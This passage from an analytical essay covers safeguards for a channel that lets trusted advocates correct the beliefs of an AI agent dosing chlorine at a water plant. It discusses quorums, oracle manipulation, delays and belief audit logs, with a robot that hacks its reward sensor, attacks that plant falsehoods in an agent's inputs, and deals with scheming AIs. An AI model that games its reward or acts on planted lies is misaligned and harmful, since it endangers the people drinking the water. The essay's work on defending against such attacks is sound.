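Bribing one advocate achieves much less if the agent needs to hear from two. Suppose the plant appoints three, and a message counts as privileged only if at least two of them sign it. This number is the quorum. If attackers capture each advocate with a probability of 2% a year, and one capture makes the others no more likely, the chance that they capture at least two is

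$$3(0.02)^2(0.98)+(0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12%. The expected harm from capture falls from 3.8 units to about 0.2. If the channel still corrects 60% of planted falsehoods, the total is about 2.2, compared with 5.0 for a plant with no channel. The true figure might be slightly lower, because attackers would have to control both advocates at the same time and not merely in the same year.

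But the three advocates may share a weakness, such as a flaw in the signing app or a forged laboratory report that fools all of them. Suppose half of each advocate's 2% risk comes from a cause that would affect all three at once. The chance of capturing at least two is then about 1%, nearly all of it from that shared cause, and the total harm is about 4.0, so half of the benefit of having three advocates is lost.

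Hiring more advocates barely helps. With five advocates and a quorum of three, the total is still about 3.9 because of the shared cause. Halving the shared risk lowers the total to about 3.1 with three advocates, each with the same 2% overall risk. A plant with money to spend should therefore spend it on making the advocates independent, for instance by giving them different employers, phones from different manufacturers and separate water samples.

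A quorum can also reduce the number of corrections, because two people have to find the problem. If each of three advocates independently discovers 60% of the falsehoods, at least two of the three will notice about 65% of them, so the plant does no worse than with one advocate. If each discovers only 40%, at least two will notice just 35%. If one of the advocates who discover 60% is on holiday, the other two must both notice a falsehood, which happens 36% of the time.

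The advocate who finds the problem could instead call a colleague and ask her to sign too. This is quick and protects against a stolen key if the colleague can tell who is calling. It doesn't protect against an honest mistake or a deception, because both signatures depend on the same bottle of water. A second bottle from another tap would be much better evidence, but the dose would keep rising while the advocate got it.

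Raising the quorum makes messages harder to forge but easier to block. With $n$ advocates and a quorum of $k$, attackers must capture $k$ advocates to send a false message but silence only $n-k+1$ to stop a warning. With a quorum of two out of three, both numbers are two. If all three had to sign, attackers could block every message by cutting off one advocate's phone.

### When a majority is enough

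*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general account of when an AI can learn the truth from sources that may be corrupt. The agent in the paper learns from rewards, numbers that indicate how well it is doing, but some of them are false. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

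They first prove that an agent can't be sure of doing well if the corruption could take any form. For every world the agent might be in, there is an opposite world where the good situations are bad, and a pattern of corruption that makes the two look identical. Whatever the agent does, it will do badly in one of them. The robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking a cake.

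An agent gains little by treating rewards only as evidence of what is good, which is roughly how a careful agent would treat an advocate's messages. Everitt and colleagues construct cases where such an agent does almost as badly as possible even though only two situations give false rewards. Without a way to learn which rewards are false, the agent settles in whichever situation looks best.

Part of the difficulty is that each situation is the only source of information about itself. The robot observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so no other observation can contradict it. Similarly, if a chlorine sensor is the only instrument on its pipe, there is no other reading to contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one situation from inside another, for example from a person's evaluation or a story. Such an agent can learn the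 truth about a situation if one of its sources is known to be safe. It can also do so if it has more than $2q$ sources and at most $q$ of them are corrupt, because the uncorrupted sources then agree and outnumber the corrupt ones.

When $q=1$, the agent needs three sources, as in the plant's arrangement of three advocates. It would need five to withstand the capture of two. But the agent can't verify that at most $q$ sources are corrupt. If all of them are corrupt in a consistent way, the agent can't distinguish this from the case where they are all honest. The guarantee therefore holds in full if one advocate is captured, but fails completely if a common cause corrupts all three.

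The theorem also shows how valuable a single safe source is. A plant might do better to protect one meter very well than to add several ordinary advocates, provided that its engineers are right that the meter is safe. The result doesn't transfer perfectly, since it is about rewards and assumes that honest sources agree exactly. Two honest advocates might measure 0.8 and 0.9 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and a strict vote would then produce no majority. When the reports are numbers, designers can use the median instead, as some financial systems do.

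### Price feeds for automated finance

Some programs on cryptocurrency networks hold and lend money automatically. They have no direct access to market prices, so they depend on a data feed called an oracle. Anyone who can change the prices in this feed can make a program pay out money it shouldn't, much as someone who controls the plant's sensors can make the agent change the dose.

In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg withdrew over $110 million from Mango Markets, an exchange run by such programs. The CFTC (2023), an American financial regulator, alleged that he first built up large positions whose value depended on MNGO, the exchange's own token, then rapidly bought MNGO on the three other exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. The price the oracle reported rose more than thirteenfold in 30 minutes, and he used his inflated positions as collateral for the withdrawal.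 He later returned about $67 million.

Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that a judge threw out his convictions for fraud and manipulation and acquitted him of a third charge. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district and had also failed to show a material misrepresentation on the wire fraud charge.

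In the CFTC's account, one buyer moved the price on all three exchanges without a break-in or forged data. Each exchange could have signed its price honestly, and the middle price would still have been badly wrong. The dispute over misrepresentation is also relevant, because a feed can mislead the program that relies on it even if nobody has clearly told a lie. A rule that advocates must be honest therefore wouldn't prevent this kind of attack.

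MakerDAO's system issues a digital currency called dai against deposited collateral. It combines many prices for the collateral and then waits before using the result. MakerDAO's *Median* describes the first step. Anyone can deliver a batch of prices, but the program checks that a different approved signer signed each one and that all of them are newer than the last update. It then takes the middle price. With 15 prices, seven dishonest signers could shift the result, but not outside the range that the honest signers reported.

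MakerDAO requires an odd number of signatures and recommends having spare signers so that one failure doesn't freeze the price. If 15 have to sign, it recommends that at least 17 or 18 be available. The plant's quorum of two out of three includes one spare. For a measurement, all three advocates could report a number and the agent could use the middle one. If a captured advocate reported 5.0 and the honest readings were 0.8 and 0.9, the agent would use 0.9. For a question such as whether someone is spoofing the sensors, the advocates would still have to vote.

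After taking the middle price, the system waits before using it. MakerDAO's *Oracle Security Module (OSM)* sets the delay at one hour by default, to give people time to notice a false price and stop the feed. A similar delay at Mango might have let people notice the sudden rise before he could borrow against it.

The delay can be much shorter than an hour, because the module allows an update at the start of each clock hour, however recent the previous one was. A false price queued at 1:59 may take effect at 2:00. MakerDAO accepted this so that people would know exactly when to check. It also warns that administrators could point the module at a malicious source or stop it for no good reason, and says the only solution is to be careful about who gets those powers.

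### Waiting and checking

A delay is easier to accept when the agent is setting a price than when it is setting a chlorine dose, because attackers who have spoofed the sensors go on overdosing the city while the agent waits. The plant could instead require messages to point to evidence the agent can examine. The claim "The sensors are being spoofed" would then carry little weight by itself, but the advocate could add that a second meter downstream gives a different reading, or that the readings won't respond if the agent changes the dose slightly. This protects against lies from any kind of captor, including a bribed or deceived advocate, as long as the captor doesn't also control the evidence. It also blocks some true warnings, especially when attackers control every instrument and the agent most needs an advocate.

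The yearly example gives a rough idea of when each rule is worth its cost. For checking, the earlier figures were that the channel corrects 50% of falsehoods and that the agent believes 30% of lies. For the delay, suppose that someone catches 80% of lies within the hour, but that true corrections do only half as much good because they come late. These are the total expected harms:

| | One advocate | Two of three, independent risks | Two of three, half the risk shared |
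|---|---|---|---|
| Believed almost always, at once | 5.8 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Agent checks the evidence | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| One-hour delay | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

With one advocate, both rules help. With three independent advocates, both make things worse, because so few lies get through that losing corrections does more harm than the rules prevent. When the advocates share half their risk, checking is still clearly useful, but the delay makes almost no difference. The figures are invented, but they suggest that designers should consider what each safeguard adds to the others before including it.

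The plant could also use different rules for different actions. The agent could call the shift engineer as soon as one advocate sends a warning, return to the fixed dose once two have signed, and wait an hour before doing anything it can't easily undo. This would keep most of the speed where it matters, though attackers would look for a quick action that the designers had wrongly thought harmless.

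### Messages that can only make the agent more cautious

A captured channel seems less dangerous if its messages can only make the agent more careful. MakerDAO's emergency oracles are limited in this way. They can shut down a price feed, but restarting it requires a decision by the system's governance. During a freeze, borrowers can still add collateral or repay debt, but they can't withdraw collateral or borrow more. Such a rule suits a lending system because more collateral and less debt nearly always make it safer.

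A water plant has no such direction. Too little chlorine lets disease through, too much is harmful, and closing the outlet leaves hospitals and fire hydrants without water. An attacker who writes "the reservoir is contaminated, close the outlet" is asking the agent to be cautious, and succeeds completely if it complies. In the second version of the water story, when the shortage was real, the attacker wanted the agent to return to the fixed dose, which also sounds cautious.

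So the designers would have to list actions that are minor and easy to reverse, such as asking for a new sample or holding the dose steady for ten minutes. If the most harm a lie can cause is 20 units instead of 200, the expected harm from capturing a single advocate falls from 3.8 to 0.38. But the rule doesn't reduce the expected harm if a false alarm that stops treatment also does 200 units.

A caution-only channel also can't carry reassurance. If attackers have used a forged maintenance report to convince the agent that its sensors are compromised, the advocate can't use the channel to tell it that the sensors are working, because that would make the agent less cautious.

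A possible compromise is to let any one advocate pause an action but require two to resume it. True warnings would take effect faster, but attackers could cause a pause by capturing any one of the three advocates, which has about a 5.9% chance of happening each year. If a false pause does 20 units of harm, this adds about 1.1 units a year, half the total harm under the independent quorum. If a false pause does 1 unit, it adds almost nothing. Attackers might also send many small alarms until the engineers begin to ignore them, so even a pause that does little harm would need a limit on how often one person can use it.

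### Restricted subjects and expiry dates

Designers could also limit what the advocates can talk about. At the plant, a privileged message might be a form with spaces for a sensor's number, a measured chlorine level and the time of the sample. A captor could then lie about chlorine, but couldn't announce a parasite or tell the agent to ignore the shift engineer. Blocking the message about the engineer matters most, because a claim about whom to trust can protect all the captor's other lies.

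The form also stops a captor from adding persuasive arguments to a lie. But an honest advocate may discover something the form doesn't cover. If there really is a parasite, for example, she would have to report it to the engineers and let them act without the agent's help, or send it as an ordinary message that the agent might doubt. The program that checks messages should enforce the form, because a model that receives free text may not reliably ignore the forbidden parts.

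An expiry time limits how long a lie can last. The agent might stop relying on a claim about the sensors after six hours unless the advocates renew it. A captor who still holds the channel can renew the lie, so expiry helps mainly after the capture ends. If the plant regains control of the channel at noon, every false claim the captor sent will have lapsed by six in the evening, even if the engineers never find all of them.

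Expiry also makes true corrections less durable. If a real attack on the sensors lasts for days, the advocates have to keep renewing their warning, and attackers can make the agent trust the spoofed readings again by blocking one renewal. The agent should therefore treat an expired warning as a reason to ask someone, not as evidence that the sensors are working again.

### Recording why the agent believes something

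Expiry would matter less if the engineers could find every belief that came from a captured channel. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping an agent's beliefs in a record outside the language model. Li, Wang and colleagues use "belief" to mean a commitment that the system stores and acts on, without claiming that models believe things as people do. Each entry contains the belief's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and a score for how open the belief is to manipulation.

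At the plant, an entry might state that sensors 1 to 4 are being spoofed, with a strength of 0.9, based on signed messages from two advocates. If one advocate later reports that her phone was stolen, the engineers can find every belief that depends on her signature and have the agent reconsider it. Without this record, they would know that the channel had carried lies but not which of the agent's later decisions the lies had influenced.

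The proposal also includes a "Cognitive Firewall", which blocks or reduces a large change of belief when the evidence for it is weak and the change seems to exploit a vulnerability. When several sources agree, another check tests whether they are independent, offer evidence or appear to have coordinated. This addresses the problem of a shared cause, as in the quorum example. Three messages that repeat one laboratory report should count as roughly one piece of evidence, however many people signed them.

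Li and colleagues also separate the evidence for a claim from the reliability of the person who made it. Their example is the party game Werewolf, in which one hidden wolf accuses another to win the villagers' trust. Someone who captured the plant's channel could win trust in a similar way, by reporting real sensor faults for three weeks before lying. An agent that judged the evidence and the source separately could accept the true reports without coming to trust their source more. Li and colleagues support this with simulations whose rules they chose, so the results mainly show that the idea is coherent.

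In an early test of a prototype firewall, a model without the firewall gave unsafe responses in 67.92% of 1,013 cases of deceptive material containing both images and text. The firewall reduced this to 8.19% and wrongly blocked 1.00% of harmless cases. In another 400 cases involving attacks on an agent's tools and memory, the agent selected the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time without the firewall and never with it.

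A false-blocking rate of 1% would be a minor drawback, but a firewall might well block the advocate's warnings more often than that. Unlike typical harmless cases, they arrive suddenly, require a large change of belief and often contradict everything else that the agent can see. The prototype's tests didn't include a trusted person giving a surprising but true correction.

Li and colleagues warn that the same tools could be misused. A platform that tracked which of its users' beliefs were easiest to change could use that information to manipulate those users. An intruder at the plant could read the record to learn which lies the agent was most likely to accept, so the plant would have to protect the record about as carefully as the channel.

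### Who should be an advocate

The developer's staff are an obvious choice because they understand the model and already have other ways to change what it believes. But the company can dismiss them, and they may be slow to tell the agent that the company's own software is at fault. They are also far from the water, so they have to rely on other people's reports. If the same few employees write to every copy of the model, anyone who gained control of them could affect many cities at once.

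The city's representative can fill the bottle herself. She is supposed to serve the people who drink the water, and the city can remove her if she does the job badly. But the city may sometimes want the agent to believe something false, such as that chlorine was normal on a day when the city would otherwise have to report a violation. Representatives of private users raise a more general problem, because people often lie to AI systems to get help they would otherwise be refused, and a privileged channel for every user would make those lies more effective.

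Outside trustees would depend less on either side. *Making deals with early schemers* proposes something like this for deals in which a developer pays an AI to reveal that its goals differ from the developer's, the kind of deal that honesty tags were meant to support. Since an AI can't sign a contract or sue, the trustees of a foundation would represent its interests, hold the money and help decide how to spend it in ways that are legal and don't endanger humanity. The AI would then mainly have to trust the foundation rather than the company.

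The foundation's job is to make and pay for deals, which is different from informing an AI about attacks on its inputs. A trustee who represents an AI's interests might feel obliged to tell it that a dangerous-looking opportunity is a safety test, which would ruin the test. An advocate's duty should therefore be narrower than a trustee's. She must not say anything false through the channel, and she must correct falsehoods that attackers have planted, but she doesn't have to tell the AI everything she knows or take its side against the public.

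Trustees could also betray their duty. *Making deals with early schemers* suggests trying to bind them by law, but expects this to be hard because the legal system wasn't built for it, so it also suggests choosing people who care about the mission. Nardo (2025), discussing a similar scheme with readers in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular individuals' record of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic mechanisms. This is probably right about honesty at the plant, but a trustee with a perfect record could still lose her phone or believe a forged report.

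One reader objected that an AI would struggle to verify that the company had really made the contract and wasn't faking the AI's surroundings. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem, but thought an AI with wide access to the outside world would be harder to fool, since it is easier to fake an email from a known person than a video call. An outside advocate at the plant faces the same difficulty if her messages reach the agent only through the developer's software. She may be independent, but the developer could still block her messages or invent new ones.

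The plant could appoint one advocate of each kind and require two to agree. Then the developer couldn't suppress a warning about its own software if the city and the trustee both signed it, and the city couldn't hide a violation without someone else's help. This would also reduce the shared risk, but not remove it. The three advocates would have different employers and would probably hear different lies, but they might still use the same type of phone or rely on the same laboratory.

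The power to remove advocates needs dividing too. Someone who can dismiss an advocate can threaten her, but an advocate whom nobody can dismiss may stay in place after taking a bribe. The plant could let the other two advocates suspend her key within minutes if they suspected a capture, but make dismissing her a slower process that requires the body that appointed her to give reasons. A false suspension would temporarily leave the plant without its spare advocate, so the suspension should lapse unless someone confirms it.

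Whoever controls the list of approved keys has the most power. According to MakerDAO's *Oracle Module*, governance decides which signers are on its list and how many must agree. If one technician at the plant could edit the equivalent list, an attacker who captured only him could replace all three advocates' keys with the attacker's own. The plant should therefore require the existing advocates to agree before a key is added, and delay the change long enough for the people who appointed them to object. The delay does little harm, because nobody needs a new advocate in the middle of an attack.
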